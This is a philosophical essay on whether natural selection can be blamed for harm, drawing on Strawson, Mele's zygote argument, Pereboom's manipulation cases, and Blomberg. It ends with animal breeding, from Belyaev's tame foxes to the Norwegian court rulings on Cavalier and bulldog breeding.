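In *Reply to Comments on "Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective"*, Williams (1988) denies that he was speaking metaphorically. A rattlesnake kills by poisoning its victim, and its anatomy matches, in endless details, what an engineer would expect of a device for injecting venom. Williams means only this by "design", and he says it implies nothing about the designer, which could be a divine engineer or mindless trial and error.

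Williams is right that fangs are for something and lightning is not. The difference matters in practice because selection may produce stronger venom if the snakes' prey become harder to poison, whereas lightning does not adapt to lightning rods. But it does not matter to blame, because a good fit between fangs and their function does not enable the snake or natural selection to respond to moral considerations. The victim of a snakebite therefore has no more of a grievance than the victim of a lightning strike.

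### Facts, values and the moral sense

More broadly, Ruse objects that Williams draws a moral conclusion from biology. Huxley had criticised writers such as Herbert Spencer for treating evolution as a foundation for right conduct, a mistake that the philosopher G. E. Moore later named the "naturalistic fallacy". Williams describes his own position as the antithesis of that fallacy, because he holds that what is, in the biological world, normally ought not to be. Ruse thinks this is the same mistake in reverse, since facts about evolution can no more prove something wrong than they can prove it right.

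Ruse is right that facts alone can't establish a moral claim. But Williams's argument follows a rule that Goslee quotes from Paul Thompson, that an argument for a moral claim must use a moral claim. Williams assumes that killing and suffering are bad, which hardly anyone would dispute, and uses biology to show how much of both there is and why there will be more. Pacifists argue the same way when they cite casualty figures, without being accused of a fallacy.

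Ruse's point has more force against another of Williams's claims, that we should be suspicious of attitudes that arise from the biology of family life because they serve narrow genetic interests. The mother at the clinic may be wrong to jump the queue, but the fact that her love for her son helped to spread genes does not show that she is. Cobb (1988) argues in *Befriending an Amoral Nature* that concern for one's kin is not inherently evil and that we should try to extend the feeling of kinship to all of humanity. Williams replies that the same kin selection also favours neglecting or abusing stepchildren. But neglect is bad because it harms the stepchildren, and it would be just as bad if it had no evolutionary history.

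Ruse also presents Williams with a dilemma about the human moral sense, which they both think evolved. If the moral sense is as selfish as everything else that evolved, we have no reason to trust it when we use it to condemn nature. If it is good, natural selection can produce good things, and a thing is not bad just because it comes from "selfish genes".

Williams in effect accepts the second half of the dilemma but says that the good result was an accident. Because selection has no foresight, abilities that spread for selfish reasons can later serve different ends. Hands that evolved for swinging through trees can turn doorknobs, and people can use a talent for manipulating their neighbours to raise money for strangers. Ruse thinks instead that the moral sense is itself an adaptation. They disagree about biology, but whichever of them is right, the process that produced the moral sense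 did not intend to produce it.

Hrdy, whose studies of langurs supplied some of Williams's evidence, raises a different worry in *Comments on George Williams's Essay on Morality and Nature* (1988). She admires people who rebel against their "selfish replicators" but thinks their task is nearly insurmountable. She doubts that anyone can devise a broadly acceptable moral system free of constraints from our history as selfish creatures who favour kin. She opens with C. P. Snow's remark that if baboons learned to talk, their first words would be "stiff with moral indignation". Williams welcomes her comment without inconsistency, because she asks whether we can do better than nature, not whether nature has done wrong. Her doubt is a bigger problem for anyone who treats human indignation as an impartial verdict.

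The main conflict between Williams and Ruse is narrower than it looks. Neither blames anyone, and both think we should resist some of what evolution has produced. Ruse gives the example of diseases, which he says we should fight because they harm people. Unlike Williams, he thinks it is meaningless to call such things innately evil, because he sees morality as a practice that helps creatures like us live together and needs no further foundation.

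Cobb says that moral judgements of nature are inappropriate, yet as a Christian theologian he affirms that creation is good. He explains that this is not an ethical judgement, because it concerns creation's intrinsic value and leaves open whether creatures are morally good. If Cobb can call creation good in this sense, Williams can call natural selection bad in a similar sense. Williams could give up the word "immoral" and keep almost everything else he says.

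### Injustice in nature and in markets

A woman who inherits a painful disease may call it unjust, and she seems to mean more than that it is bad. A complaint of injustice is normally against someone who broke a rule or withheld what they owed.

In *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), the economist Friedrich Hayek argues that, strictly speaking, only human conduct can be just or unjust. A state of affairs that nobody can change may be good or bad, but it can't be unjust. Hayek applies this to markets. Suppose a baker loses his business because his customers start to prefer the bakery across the road. He may have done nothing to deserve it, but his loss resulted from many people's separate choices, and no one decided on it. Hayek would say that if everyone kept to fair rules, nobody treated the baker unjustly. Hayek concedes that many market outcomes would be very unjust if somebody had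 deliberately allocated them.

John Rawls argues in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that it is neither just nor unjust that nature distributes talents as it does, or that people are born into particular social positions. But the way institutions deal with these facts can be just or unjust. In his view, an aristocracy is unjust because it makes birth the basis of privilege, even though nobody chose who would be born a duke.

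Hayek does not deny that rules can be unjust, so he and Rawls agree about more than their reputations suggest. They disagree about whether the people who maintain a set of rules are responsible for the pattern of results. Rawls's view that they are seems more plausible. A legislature that abolishes poor relief can foresee that some people will go hungry, even if it cannot foresee who, so saying that it never allocated hunger to anyone in particular would be a weak defence.

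Natural selection cannot be unjust on either Hayek's view or Rawls's, because no one makes its rules. For example, a single copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people against malaria, which is why the gene became common in some parts of the world, but people with two copies have sickle-cell disease. On both views, selection has done these people no injustice. But if a health service pays to treat other inherited diseases and neglects this one, they have a complaint against the health service.

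### Resentment

Modern discussions of blame often start from P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for our responses, such as resentment and gratitude, to the good or ill will that people show us. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will normally resent him only if he showed contempt or at least a lack of care.

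Resentment can become inappropriate in two ways. "He didn't see your hand" shows that this act expressed no ill will, though you might rightly resent the same man for something he does tomorrow. "He's only a baby" suggests that he is not someone to resent at all, at least for now. In the second case, Strawson says, we take an "objective attitude" and think about how to manage, treat or train the person. We can still feel fear, pity and even some kinds of love towards them, but not resentment.

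Nobody has ever had reason to take any other attitude to natural selection. Babies grow up, and some people who are too ill to be proper objects of resentment recover, but selection has never had a will to show anyone. People may still feel something like resentment towards it. In a passage that Williams quotes, the writer Annie Dillard says that she crawled out of a sea of amino acids and must now shake her fist at that sea "and cry shame". Her reaction makes good sense as horror at what happens in nature, but as resentment it has no proper object, since the sea did not hold her in contempt.

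Strawson also thought that our proneness to the reactive attitudes is part of human life and needs no justification from outside. This does not exempt resentment of nature from criticism, because he allows plenty of criticism inside the practice. One of the practice's own rules is that resentment should give way once we learn that there was no ill will. It is understandable for a man to kick a table he has just walked into, but he is making a mistake if he still resents the table a week later.

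### Gratitude

Barash criticises natural selection as a moral example, but he writes that evolution "deserves our gratitude" for producing all living things. Strawson treats gratitude as the counterpart of resentment and a response to good will, so it is hard to see how natural selection could deserve it.

In *Gratitude to Nature* (2018), Tony Manela rejects two reasons for thinking that we ought to be grateful to nature. The first is that nature is a fitting object of gratitude. Manela holds that gratitude to a benefactor is a response to benevolence, which nature lacks. The second is that being grateful to nature expresses or strengthens a virtue. This seems no more convincing, since the virtue of gratitude presumably includes knowing whom to thank.

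Manela also distinguishes being grateful *to* someone from being grateful *that* something is the case, which he thinks is appreciation rather than gratitude. A hiker can be grateful that the rain has stopped without being grateful to anyone. Barash's remark is reasonable if it means that we should appreciate being alive and having such a variety of creatures around us.

Some philosophers think gratitude towards nature can be appropriate. Karen Bardsley argued in 2013 that it can be rational even without believing that nature has intentions. The idea has some appeal. People who have received a great deal without earning it shouldn't treat it as their due, and "appreciation" may sound too much like what we feel for a good meal. Gratitude also makes people want to give something back, so someone who has walked in a wood all her life may want to look after it.

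Even if this is a good case for gratitude to a wood, it does not extend to natural selection. We can benefit a wood because it can flourish or die, but we cannot benefit natural selection, which has no welfare and goes on among bacteria in a hospital drain just as it does anywhere else. The mother at the clinic can be deeply glad that she loves her son, but if she wants to thank somebody for it, her own parents would be better candidates.

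### Responsibility without fault

Strawson's account ties blame to the will behind an act. But some philosophers think people can be responsible for a bad event simply because they had a part in it, whatever their will was like. Natural selection had a part in the mother's partiality and in the deaths of infant langurs, so this view may seem to make it responsible.

Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, describes a builder called Ed who has contracted to finish a college dormitory by 15 August. Ed does his job carefully, but an unlikely run of strikes, accidents and bad weather holds up his suppliers, and the building is late. Although he is not at fault, he owes the college an apology and an explanation, and he may have to accept a lower fee.

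Adams explains this by Ed's relationship to the college and the project. Ed agreed to take charge, was free to run things his own way and stood to profit, so he "owns" the risks of his decisions. The college needed to count on him for a building, not just for his best efforts. Adams refuses to define this kind of responsibility in terms of causes, and he says that someone can have it without deserving blame.

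*Blameworthiness Without Culpability* argues that even blame can be appropriate when nobody has done wrong. In one of its examples, Joe is backing slowly out of his driveway when his neighbour Mary's dog, which has never got loose before, jumps the fence and runs behind the car. Joe injures the dog badly. Mary shouldn't expect him to pay for an operation he can't afford, but she can expect him to say he is sorry that he hit her dog, not just that it got hurt. If he told her that she could have done more to prevent the accident, we would think he was a sort of monster.

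In a sadder example, a boy called Billy slips beside a neighbour's swimming pool and bumps his head. The neighbour, Kelly, watches him closely for hours and sees nothing wrong, but Billy has a hidden brain injury and dies. His mother asks why Kelly did not take him to hospital sooner. Kelly had no way of knowing how badly he was hurt, but she should answer the question and acknowledge her part in what happened.

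On this account, blame usually picks out who was involved, judges that they did wrong, and tells them that others now expect something of them, such as an apology. It can also do the first and third of these without the judgement of wrongdoing. T. M. Scanlon would call this "objective stigma" rather than blame, because he thinks blame requires a judgement about how the person regarded others. *Blameworthiness Without Culpability* replies that when Billy's mother asks her question, she is suggesting that Kelly *may* have been at fault and inviting her to respond. Perhaps this shows only that people can reasonably blame someone before they know all the facts.

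Whichever word we use, this kind of responsibility does not extend to natural selection. *Blameworthiness Without Culpability* itself distinguishes its cases from that of a farmer who blames the weather for a bad crop, because Joe and Kelly had the capacity to act differently. They can also respond to what they have done. If Joe drove off without a word, Mary would learn something about how little he cares for other people's feelings. Nothing that natural selection does next could show concern or a lack of concern for the infants that langurs have killed. Adams's explanation does not fit natural selection either, since nobody put it in charge of anything or had a promise from it to rely on.

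The limit is clear in the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a pedestrian through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel a special regret that we would not expect of a bystander. We expect nothing of the lorry, though it played at least as large a part in the death as the driver did.

Other defenders of responsibility without fault also start from people. Tannenbaum, in *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame*, argues that people who are already moral agents can be responsible for a harm even when the act was neither wrong nor blameworthy. *Faultless Guilt* (2016) argues that relationships can sometimes replace fault as the basis of criminal liability. These writers don't require fault but still require competence, so they can accept the amended argument's first premise, that whatever is morally responsible must be able to respond to moral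 considerations or judge reasons.

### Looking for an agent behind harm

People who accept all this may still feel that somebody must have caused something so terrible. In *Blaming God for Our Pain* (2010), the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner suggest that this is because we understand moral events as involving two parties, one who acts and one who suffers or benefits. *A feminine advantage in the domain of harm*, a review that draws on this theory, describes how people who see a victim may imagine a perpetrator to complete the pair.

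In one of Gray and Wegner's studies, people read a story about a family having a picnic in a valley when the water suddenly rises. In the four versions of the story, the flood either spoils the family's lunch or drowns them all, and either a dam worker causes it or no human cause is mentioned. Readers were most inclined to hold God responsible when the family drowned and there was no dam worker.

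Gray and Wegner also compared American states and found that belief in God was stronger where people suffered more, even after controlling for income and education. This is weaker evidence, because suffering people may turn to God for comfort rather than because they need someone to blame. The picnic study avoids that problem because participants read about strangers whose fate the researchers chose. But its questions were about God, so it does not show that people treat natural selection the same way.

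It would not be surprising if some did. *COVID-19 and the Secular Theodicy* argues that the old question of why a good God permits evil persists without belief in God. People who no longer think a God could be to blame for a pandemic still ask who is. "Mother Nature" is an easy answer, since we already talk about her as if she were a person. But a terrible harm with no human culprit may well produce a strong feeling that something must be guilty, whether or not anything is, so feeling this way about selection and the langur infants' deaths is not evidence that selection is guilty of them.

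## Origins: creatures made by blind forces and creatures made by a designer

If natural selection is not to blame for the mother's partiality, perhaps she is. But she did not choose to love her son more than other children, and it may seem unfair to hold her responsible for acting on a goal that a mindless process helped give her. Would it be any fairer if someone had designed her to have that goal?

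Philosophers have worked on this mostly as part of a dispute about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Compatibilists think people could be morally responsible even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists disagree. Philosophers in this dispute have told several stories about people whose makers planned what they would do.

### Diana and Ernie

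In a story that the philosopher Alfred Mele published in 2006, a goddess called Diana assembles a zygote, or fertilised egg, inside a woman called Mary because Diana wants a certain event to happen thirty years later. Her universe is deterministic, and she knows its laws and its exact state. She works out from these that the zygote will grow into a man, Ernie, who in thirty years will think carefully, judge that a certain act is best and do it, bringing about the event. Mele adds that Diana has planned all of Ernie's other acts too.

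Ernie is mentally healthy, has excellent self-control and reasons well from good information. Nobody coerces him. He meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set for responsibility, such as responding to reasons. Suppose that the act is a murder. Mele's argument, which Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, quotes in full, goes roughly as follows:

1. Because of how his zygote came about in his deterministic universe, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
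2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came about and how any normal human zygote comes about in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and moral responsibility.

Someone might defend the first premise by comparing Ernie to a robot whose designers programmed its responses. Mele defends the second by imagining another deterministic universe in which "blind forces" produce exactly the same zygote in Mary at the same moment. Ernie then lives exactly the same life. In both universes, he has no say in what produced the zygote, what the rest of the world was like at the time, or what the laws of nature are. So it is hard to see how he could be responsible in one universe and not in the other. Mele does not accept the conclusion, because he is undecided about the first premise.

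Natural selection is one of the blind forces that produce any ordinary zygote, so the second premise applies to the mother if her universe is deterministic. If the premise is true, she is exactly as responsible as she would be if a goddess had made her to do the same things. But the threat to her responsibility comes from determinism, not from natural selection. Selection helped give her a disposition to favour her son, but many parents with the same disposition wait their turn.

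In *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, Todd offers a reason to think Ernie is unfree. In his version, Diana wants Ernie to lie but also wants him to be free to tell the truth. Ernie is torn, yet as the moment approaches, Diana sits back and twiddles her thumbs. Todd thinks she would be nervous if she had really left the choice up to him.

We can often predict what people will do without thinking them unfree. A man may know that his wife will order vanilla ice cream, because she always does. Todd answers that Ernie, unlike the wife, sees strong reasons on both sides. He adds that Diana's calm is only evidence that Ernie is unfree and does not make him so. If she forgot the results of her calculations, she would become nervous, but Ernie would be no freer. Todd therefore thinks Ernie would be just as unfree in the universe without Diana.

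### Plum and the chance machine

Derk Pereboom argues for incompatibilism through a series of cases. In each, a man called Plum kills a Ms White for selfish reasons. He has no irresistible desire to kill her, and he usually acts morally when his selfish reasons are weaker. Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, quotes the four cases, which are roughly these:

1. Neuroscientists created Plum and can control his thoughts from moment to moment. They press buttons that make him reason selfishly just before he decides.
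2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they cannot control him directly.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to do anything about it.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world, and ordinary causes made him just as selfish.

Pereboom expects us to judge that Plum is not responsible in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next is relevant to responsibility, so Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. According to Pereboom, Plum is not responsible in any of the four cases because his act always results from a deterministic process that began with things beyond his control.

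An obvious objection is that other people manipulate Plum at the start of the series but not at the end. Pereboom replies by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that does the same thing but arose spontaneously, without intelligent design. If Plum is still not responsible, the reason cannot be that other people manipulated him. Compatibilists could say that manipulation by people *or machines* removes responsibility, but Pereboom thinks their only reason to say this would be to save their theory. Matheson considers the machine pivotal. If we agree that Plum is not responsible in that case, we can no longer block the argument by pointing out that nobody manipulates ordinary people.

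Like natural selection, the chance machine has no mind and no designer. How similar they are otherwise depends on which case we put the machine into. In the first case, the machine would interfere with Plum's thinking while he was deciding, and we might excuse him for that reason alone. Kristin Demetriou has argued that such thorough control would leave Plum no longer an agent, since his thoughts would not produce one another. Matheson replies that the neuroscientists need only add to the influence of Plum's own thoughts, like a friend who badgers us into doing something we already half intend to do.

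Natural selection does not interfere with the mother's thoughts as she talks to the nurse. It is more like a machine that put Plum together once and then left him alone. It is much less obvious that a Plum made this way lacks responsibility, since we do not normally excuse murderers because mindless causes produced them.

### Three replies

One reply is that Ernie is responsible. Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed* (2011), imagines an ordinary couple, John and Mary, who use contraception but conceive Ernie anyway, and Ernie performs the act thirty years later. It plainly makes no difference to his responsibility that his parents were trying not to have a child. Nor would it matter if they had wanted a child, or a particular kind of child. Fischer thinks it still would not matter if they had timed the conception because they believed, correctly, that it would lead to this very act. In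 that case, John and Mary would be doing much the same as Diana.

In another of Fischer's examples, a clinic is short of zygotes and uses a random-number generator to choose who gets one. Mary is chosen, and while she sleeps, a robot with no conscious states implants the zygote that will become Ernie. Fischer sees no reason why Ernie would be less responsible if Diana had sneaked into the clinic and implanted the zygote herself, with detailed plans for his future. Fischer thinks the basis of Ernie's responsibility is "local", meaning that it lies in what Ernie is like when he acts.

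Fischer accepts that this leaves a stalemate, because someone who starts with Diana may conclude that even the accidental Ernie is not responsible. Michael McKenna had already reversed the order of Pereboom's cases in the same way, starting with the normal upbringing and ending with the neuroscientists. These reversals still show that Diana's story alone does not establish that ordinary people lack responsibility.

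Other philosophers look for a relevant difference between Ernie and the rest of us. Schlosser points out in *Manipulation and the zygote argument* that Diana could not get what she wants by making the zygote at an arbitrary time and place. She has to match it to everything Ernie will encounter for thirty years. Nobody has matched an ordinary person to his circumstances in this way.

Schlosser thinks that a person can be responsible for an act even if someone else arranged the circumstances that led to it. His example is Eduard, another man in Diana's universe, who was conceived and brought up without her help. Diana sets up a situation in which Eduard will make a promise and break it. Schlosser considers him responsible because the situation only brings out a character he already has. But his intuition is that Eduard would not be responsible if Diana had also arranged every circumstance that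 formed or changed his character, so that he would act as she planned, and he thinks Ernie is not responsible either.

If Schlosser is right, having had a designer like Diana would excuse the mother, but being a product of natural selection does not. But it is hard to say what Eduard lacks, since he would have formed the same character and weighed the same reasons if the same circumstances had come about by chance. He may well have a grievance against Diana for using him in her plan, but that does not obviously weaken his victims' grievance against him.

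The dispute is partly about whether responsibility depends on history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* compares sunburn with weight. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, whereas an object's weight doesn't depend on how the object came to have it. Harry Frankfurt thinks responsibility is like weight. On his view, even someone who gets an entirely new character from a manipulator is responsible for what he goes on to do with it, and it makes no difference whether manipulators or natural forces shaped him.

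Kearns takes no side on whether Ernie is free, but asks what would explain his lack of freedom if he did lack it. If Diana's planning is part of the explanation, then determinism alone does not make people unfree, and the argument cannot be extended to people whom nobody planned. If it isn't, then Ernie should seem just as unfree when her plan goes wrong.

Kearns describes several such cases, all in deterministic universes. In one, Diana miscalculates, and Ernie leads a life very different from the one she intended. In another, Ernie discovers her plan and rebels against it. Kearns thinks that many people would call Ernie free in these cases, and that only a committed incompatibilist would call him unfree.

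Todd answers that Diana's role can help us see that Ernie is unfree without making him unfree, as with her calm in Todd's own story. Schlosser replies that we have reason to doubt a judgement if the part of the story that prompts it is not what makes it true. This seems right. An incompatibilist could give an independent reason why determinism makes people unfree, but then the argument would no longer need Diana.

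### Nobody made themselves

Galen Strawson, P. F. Strawson's son, has an argument that would defeat responsibility without any manipulators, and whether or not determinism is true. It can be put like this:

1. When people act for reasons, what they do depends on how they are mentally, including what they care about.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what they do, they must be responsible for how they are, at least in the respects that matter.
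3. To be responsible for how they are, they must have chosen to be that way, and they must have made the choice on the basis of values they already had.
4. They must then be responsible for those earlier values, which requires a still earlier choice, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can complete such a series, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.

Suppose the mother had considered years ago whether to become more impartial, and had decided against it. She would have based that decision on the values she already had. If we trace those values back, we soon reach her infancy, when she had not yet chosen anything.

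Mickelson (2017), in *The Routledge Companion to Free Will*, suggests that the stories about manipulators are really about this kind of luck. She and Neil Levy think the stories support the conclusion that no one can act freely, because of luck in how we are constituted. On this reading, it makes no difference whether Diana or natural selection produced us, since we did not produce ourselves. The same reasoning would also prevent us from blaming Diana instead of the creature she made, because she did not make herself either.

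The usual answer is to reject the second step. Many compatibilists hold that responsibility depends on what people can do now, such as seeing reasons and acting on them, not on whether they chose to be this way. Nor does anyone earlier in the causal history need to have been responsible. We all learned to speak from people who could already speak, yet our distant ancestors had no language. Responsibility could have emerged gradually, as language did, and it seems to do so again whenever a child grows up.

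Strawson could reply that speaking is different because nobody deserves to suffer for speaking badly. He means a responsibility deep enough to make it just to send some people to hell and others to heaven. Perhaps nobody could deserve heaven or hell without having made themselves. But the father at the clinic wants an explanation and an apology. The mother could have waited, and she could see that his daughter was sicker, which seems enough for her to owe him both.

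A person's history still affects how we feel about them. Gary Watson discussed Robert Harris, who callously murdered two boys. Harris's life had consisted almost entirely of abuse, cruelty and detention, and people who learn this often become less sure how to blame him. Someone who thinks only present capacities matter must explain this reaction. One explanation is that his childhood, like that of JoJo, the dictator's son, matters only because of the state it left him in. Another is that we have begun to pity him, and we can pity people we also blame.

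### Whether the maker is responsible as well

Mele's second premise concerns only the responsibility of "the beings into whom the zygotes develop", not that of whoever made them. The Ernie that Diana made and the Ernie that blind forces made may be equally responsible for their murders, but only the first has a maker who may also be responsible.

Who could be responsible for the murder therefore depends both on one's view of Ernie and on how he came to exist:

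| View | Diana made the zygote | Blind forces made the zygote |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie's present capacities make him responsible | Ernie and Diana | Ernie |
| Diana's planning removes Ernie's responsibility | Diana | Ernie |
| Determinism removes everyone's responsibility | Nobody | Nobody |

The blind forces are not responsible on any of these views. An incompatibilist who wants to blame Diana would have to suppose that her own decisions are not determined.

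The top row blames both Ernie and Diana for one murder. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that the murder can be Diana's fault even if Ernie commits it freely, and reports that Mele also holds Diana responsible.

Blomberg compares two cases in which Stringer wants Mouzone dead. In the first, Stringer shoots him, knowing that pulling the trigger has an 80 per cent chance of killing him. In the second, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered someone Omar loved, and that Omar thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, knowing that this also has an 80 per cent chance of getting Mouzone killed. Omar could resist his desire for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and does so.

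In both cases, Stringer directly controls only his decision and the movements of his body, a finger in one case and his lips and tongue in the other. Blomberg adapts Sartorio's principle about responsibility for consequences to explain how Stringer can also be responsible for what follows. Under the adapted principle, someone who is responsible for an act is also responsible for its result if they intended the result and foresaw that the act would probably cause it, and if it came about roughly as they foresaw. Stringer meets these conditions whether he uses a gun or Omar. Omar is also to blame, which a gun could not be, but that does not reduce Stringer's responsibility for the death.

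Blomberg's argument assumes that people can be responsible for results that depend partly on luck, which some philosophers deny. They would blame Stringer only for what he tried to do. But he tried to bring about Mouzone's death in both cases, so they have little reason to treat the cases differently.

The law does treat them differently. Blomberg knows of no legal system that would convict Stringer for telling Omar the truth. In English and American criminal law, a free and informed act by a second person normally breaks the connection between the first person's act and the harm. Blomberg accepts that this may be a sensible policy, since courts often cannot tell what someone could have foreseen, but he does not think the second person's act breaks the moral connection.

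Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias would object that only the most robust cause of an outcome is responsible for it, roughly the cause that would still have produced it under the widest range of changes in circumstances. Omar's own intention is normally a more robust cause of the killing than anything Stringer says. For example, if Omar had seen a police car outside Mouzone's house, Stringer's words might not have led to the killing. Blomberg answers that Diana's plan is far more fragile, since a small change at any time in thirty years could ruin it. She is still responsible because she knows no such change will happen. On his view, robustness matters mainly because it usually makes results easier to foresee.

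Blomberg is unusually willing to hold one agent responsible for what another freely does, but his principle does not apply to natural selection, which neither intends nor foresees any result.

In Blomberg's view, Stringer and Omar are each to blame for the ill will that they themselves show in the killing. People may resist blaming both men because they think there is a fixed amount of blame to divide among the guilty, but Blomberg rejects this. In another of his cases, Mouzone is innocent and Stringer fools Omar with fabricated evidence. Omar may then be less to blame than if he had known the truth, but that does not in itself make Stringer more to blame. If Omar is especially brutal and Stringer had no reason to expect it, the brutality counts only against Omar.

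The mother is to blame for what she did with the understanding and control she had, and clearing natural selection of blame changes neither. Her blame would grow only if a fixed amount had to be divided between her and whatever made her, in which case it would also shrink if she turned out to have a designer. Suppose that Diana had designed her to push ahead of the sicker child. If the mother's present capacities are what count, the father could complain to her just as before, and he could also complain to Diana.

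Diana is an easy case because she foresaw and intended everything. People who make real creatures and systems know and control much less. Blomberg thinks that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another agent's wrongdoing can still be responsible for it, though less blameworthy than someone who intended it.

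## Agents who use selection: breeders and a creator God

Diana planned Ernie's life from a single cell and knew exactly how it would go. Animal breeders know much less. They choose which animals mate, but inheritance is as blind as it is in the wild. Still, breeders can see what the process is doing to the animals and change how they breed them. Many religious people believe that God created every living thing through selection.

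### Choosing which animals breed

In artificial selection, people choose the parents of the next generation. The animals still vary and their young still take after them, so the simple Price equation applies here as it did to the birds. Let $W$ be 1 for each animal the breeder picks and 0 for every other animal. The right-hand side of the equation then becomes the average trait of the chosen animals minus the average of the whole population. Offspring usually inherit only part of their parents' advantage, so breeders multiply this difference by that part, the heritability $h^2$:

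$$\Delta\bar{Z} = h^2(\bar{Z}_{\text{chosen}} - \bar{Z})$$

Suppose foxes average 2 on a ten-point tameness scale, a breeder picks foxes that average 6, and heritability is 0.25. The cubs of the chosen foxes will average 2 + 0.25 × (6 − 2) = 3.

The equation doesn't include the reason the chosen foxes had more young. In the wild it might be that they found more food, but on a farm it is that someone put them in a cage together, and we can ask that person why she wanted tame foxes.

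### The farm foxes

*Being a Dog* describes how the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev set out in 1959 to imitate animal domestication by breeding silver foxes for tameness. Soviet geneticists had lost their jobs or been jailed, so he presented the work as an attempt to improve fur farming. According to Science News' *Fox experiment is replaying domestication in fast-forward*, the researchers began by testing about 100 foxes a year and breeding about a dozen of the calmest. Belyaev then recruited Lyudmila Trut to run a larger programme. *Human Social Evolution* reports that they bred about the tamest 10 per cent of each generation.

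The researchers scored each fox at seven or eight months old, when it reached sexual maturity. Isegoria's *Everybody’s An Expert* (2005) quotes their description of the classes:

| Class | Behaviour towards people |
|---|---|
| III | Flees, or bites when someone strokes or handles it |
| II | Accepts petting and handling but shows no friendliness |
| I | Wags its tail and whines |
| IE, the "domesticated elite" | Seeks people out and whimpers for attention |

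The original scale stopped at Class I. The researchers added the elite class in the sixth generation, when some foxes had become friendlier than the scale allowed for. These foxes sought human company, a goal that hardly any of their ancestors had shown. In Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, Trut recalls that the elite made up 2 per cent of that generation and about 70 per cent of the foxes by the time she was writing.

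The researchers selected only for behaviour, but the foxes' bodies changed too. National Geographic reports floppier ears and piebald coats after nine generations. *Human Social Evolution* adds curly tails, shorter legs and snouts, and the loss of a strict mating season. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* tameness but only selection *of* floppy ears.

Trut (1999) explains in *Early Canid Domestication* that Belyaev expected selection for tameness to change the foxes' hormones and brain chemistry, since behaviour depends on them, and thought this might have far-reaching effects on how the animals developed. Tameness was his goal, and the lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol that the researchers later measured were a side effect he could foresee. But he could hardly have predicted from his theory that some foxes would have a white star on the forehead, or that the star would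 not follow the usual laws of inheritance.

Biologists still disagree about how much of this was due to tameness. *Fear and Foxes* calls the evidence for a common set of domestic traits problematic. It also points out that the foxes had ancestors on Canadian fur farms, where people valued beautiful fur and the ability to breed in captivity, so some of the changes may have begun before Belyaev's experiment.

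Whatever caused the floppy ears, once they had appeared, anyone who kept breeding the foxes knew that more cubs might have them. This hardly matters with ears, but if the cubs had been in pain, the researchers would have had no excuse by the tenth litter, even if they were blameless for the first.

### Cavaliers and bulldogs

Dog breeders have produced traits that cause pain. Henning Andreas Haga, a professor of veterinary anaesthesia, explains in Science Norway's *Why Norway has banned the breeding of Cavalier King Charles Spaniels* that people bred Cavaliers for their looks, including a small skull. In nearly every Cavalier, the skull is now too small for the brain. This defect, called Chiari-like malformation, can itself be painful and can also lead to syringomyelia, in which fluid-filled cavities form in the spinal cord. Affected dogs may howl for no apparent reason or scratch at itches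 that have no cause in the skin, and some are in so much pain that they have to be put down.

An animal protection society sued the Norwegian Kennel Club, two breed clubs and six breeders over the breeding of Cavaliers and English bulldogs. Norway's Animal Welfare Act forbids breeding that passes on genes with a negative effect on an animal's physical or mental functions. In January 2022 the Oslo District Court ruled that breeding either dog was unlawful. The appeal court upheld the ruling on Cavaliers but not on bulldogs, and the Supreme Court of Norway left both conclusions standing in *HR-2023-1901-A* (2023).

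The judges had several surveys of syringomyelia in Cavaliers:

| Survey | Dogs | Share with syringomyelia |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and the Netherlands, 2011 | 555 | 25% at one year old, 70% at six or older |
| Netherlands, 2017 | 1,020, mostly under three | 39% |
| Norway, 2023 | 89 used for breeding | 62% |

Many of these dogs show no symptoms. The court accepted that at least 15 per cent of Cavaliers have painful forms of the two conditions. The kennel club pointed to its new rules, which require breeders to scan their dogs and avoid risky pairings. But a Dutch expert said similar methods in England would take decades to bring progress, and the majority thought this too slow.

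The bulldogs' main problem is a blocked airway, which comes from breeding for a short muzzle. Vets grade it from 0 to 3 by listening to a dog before and after it trots for three minutes. A dog with grade 3 wheezes constantly and may turn blue or faint. About a fifth of the bulldogs tested in Norway had grade 2 or 3, and the court thought it unlawful to keep producing such dogs. But it allowed breeding under the club's programme because there was evidence that careful breeding helps. In Britain, 44 per cent of 66 bulldogs had grade 2 or 3 in a 2016 survey, compared with 18 per cent of more than 700 in 2022. Breeders probably brought their healthier dogs to be tested in 2022, so the real improvement may be smaller. From August 2023, the Norwegian club allowed only dogs with grade 0 or 1 to breed.

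Haga thinks the court should have stopped the breeding of bulldogs too. In *English Bulldogs can still be bred*, the Norwegian Kennel Club says that it already used the health tests the court required, so the ruling will change nothing for responsible breeders. But the court left room for a different result if the worst grades do not soon become rarer.

### What made the breeders answerable

Cavalier breeders wanted a certain kind of head, and presumably did not intend the pain that came with it. But they chose that head and could have chosen another. The Supreme Court of Norway held that breeding to enhance a pet's looks is not "worthy of protection". It would tolerate more strain in farm animals, because the purpose of the breeding counts. A lame pig suffers as much as a lame spaniel, so this distinction can be defended only if producing food is a better reason for breeding than improving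 a pet's looks.

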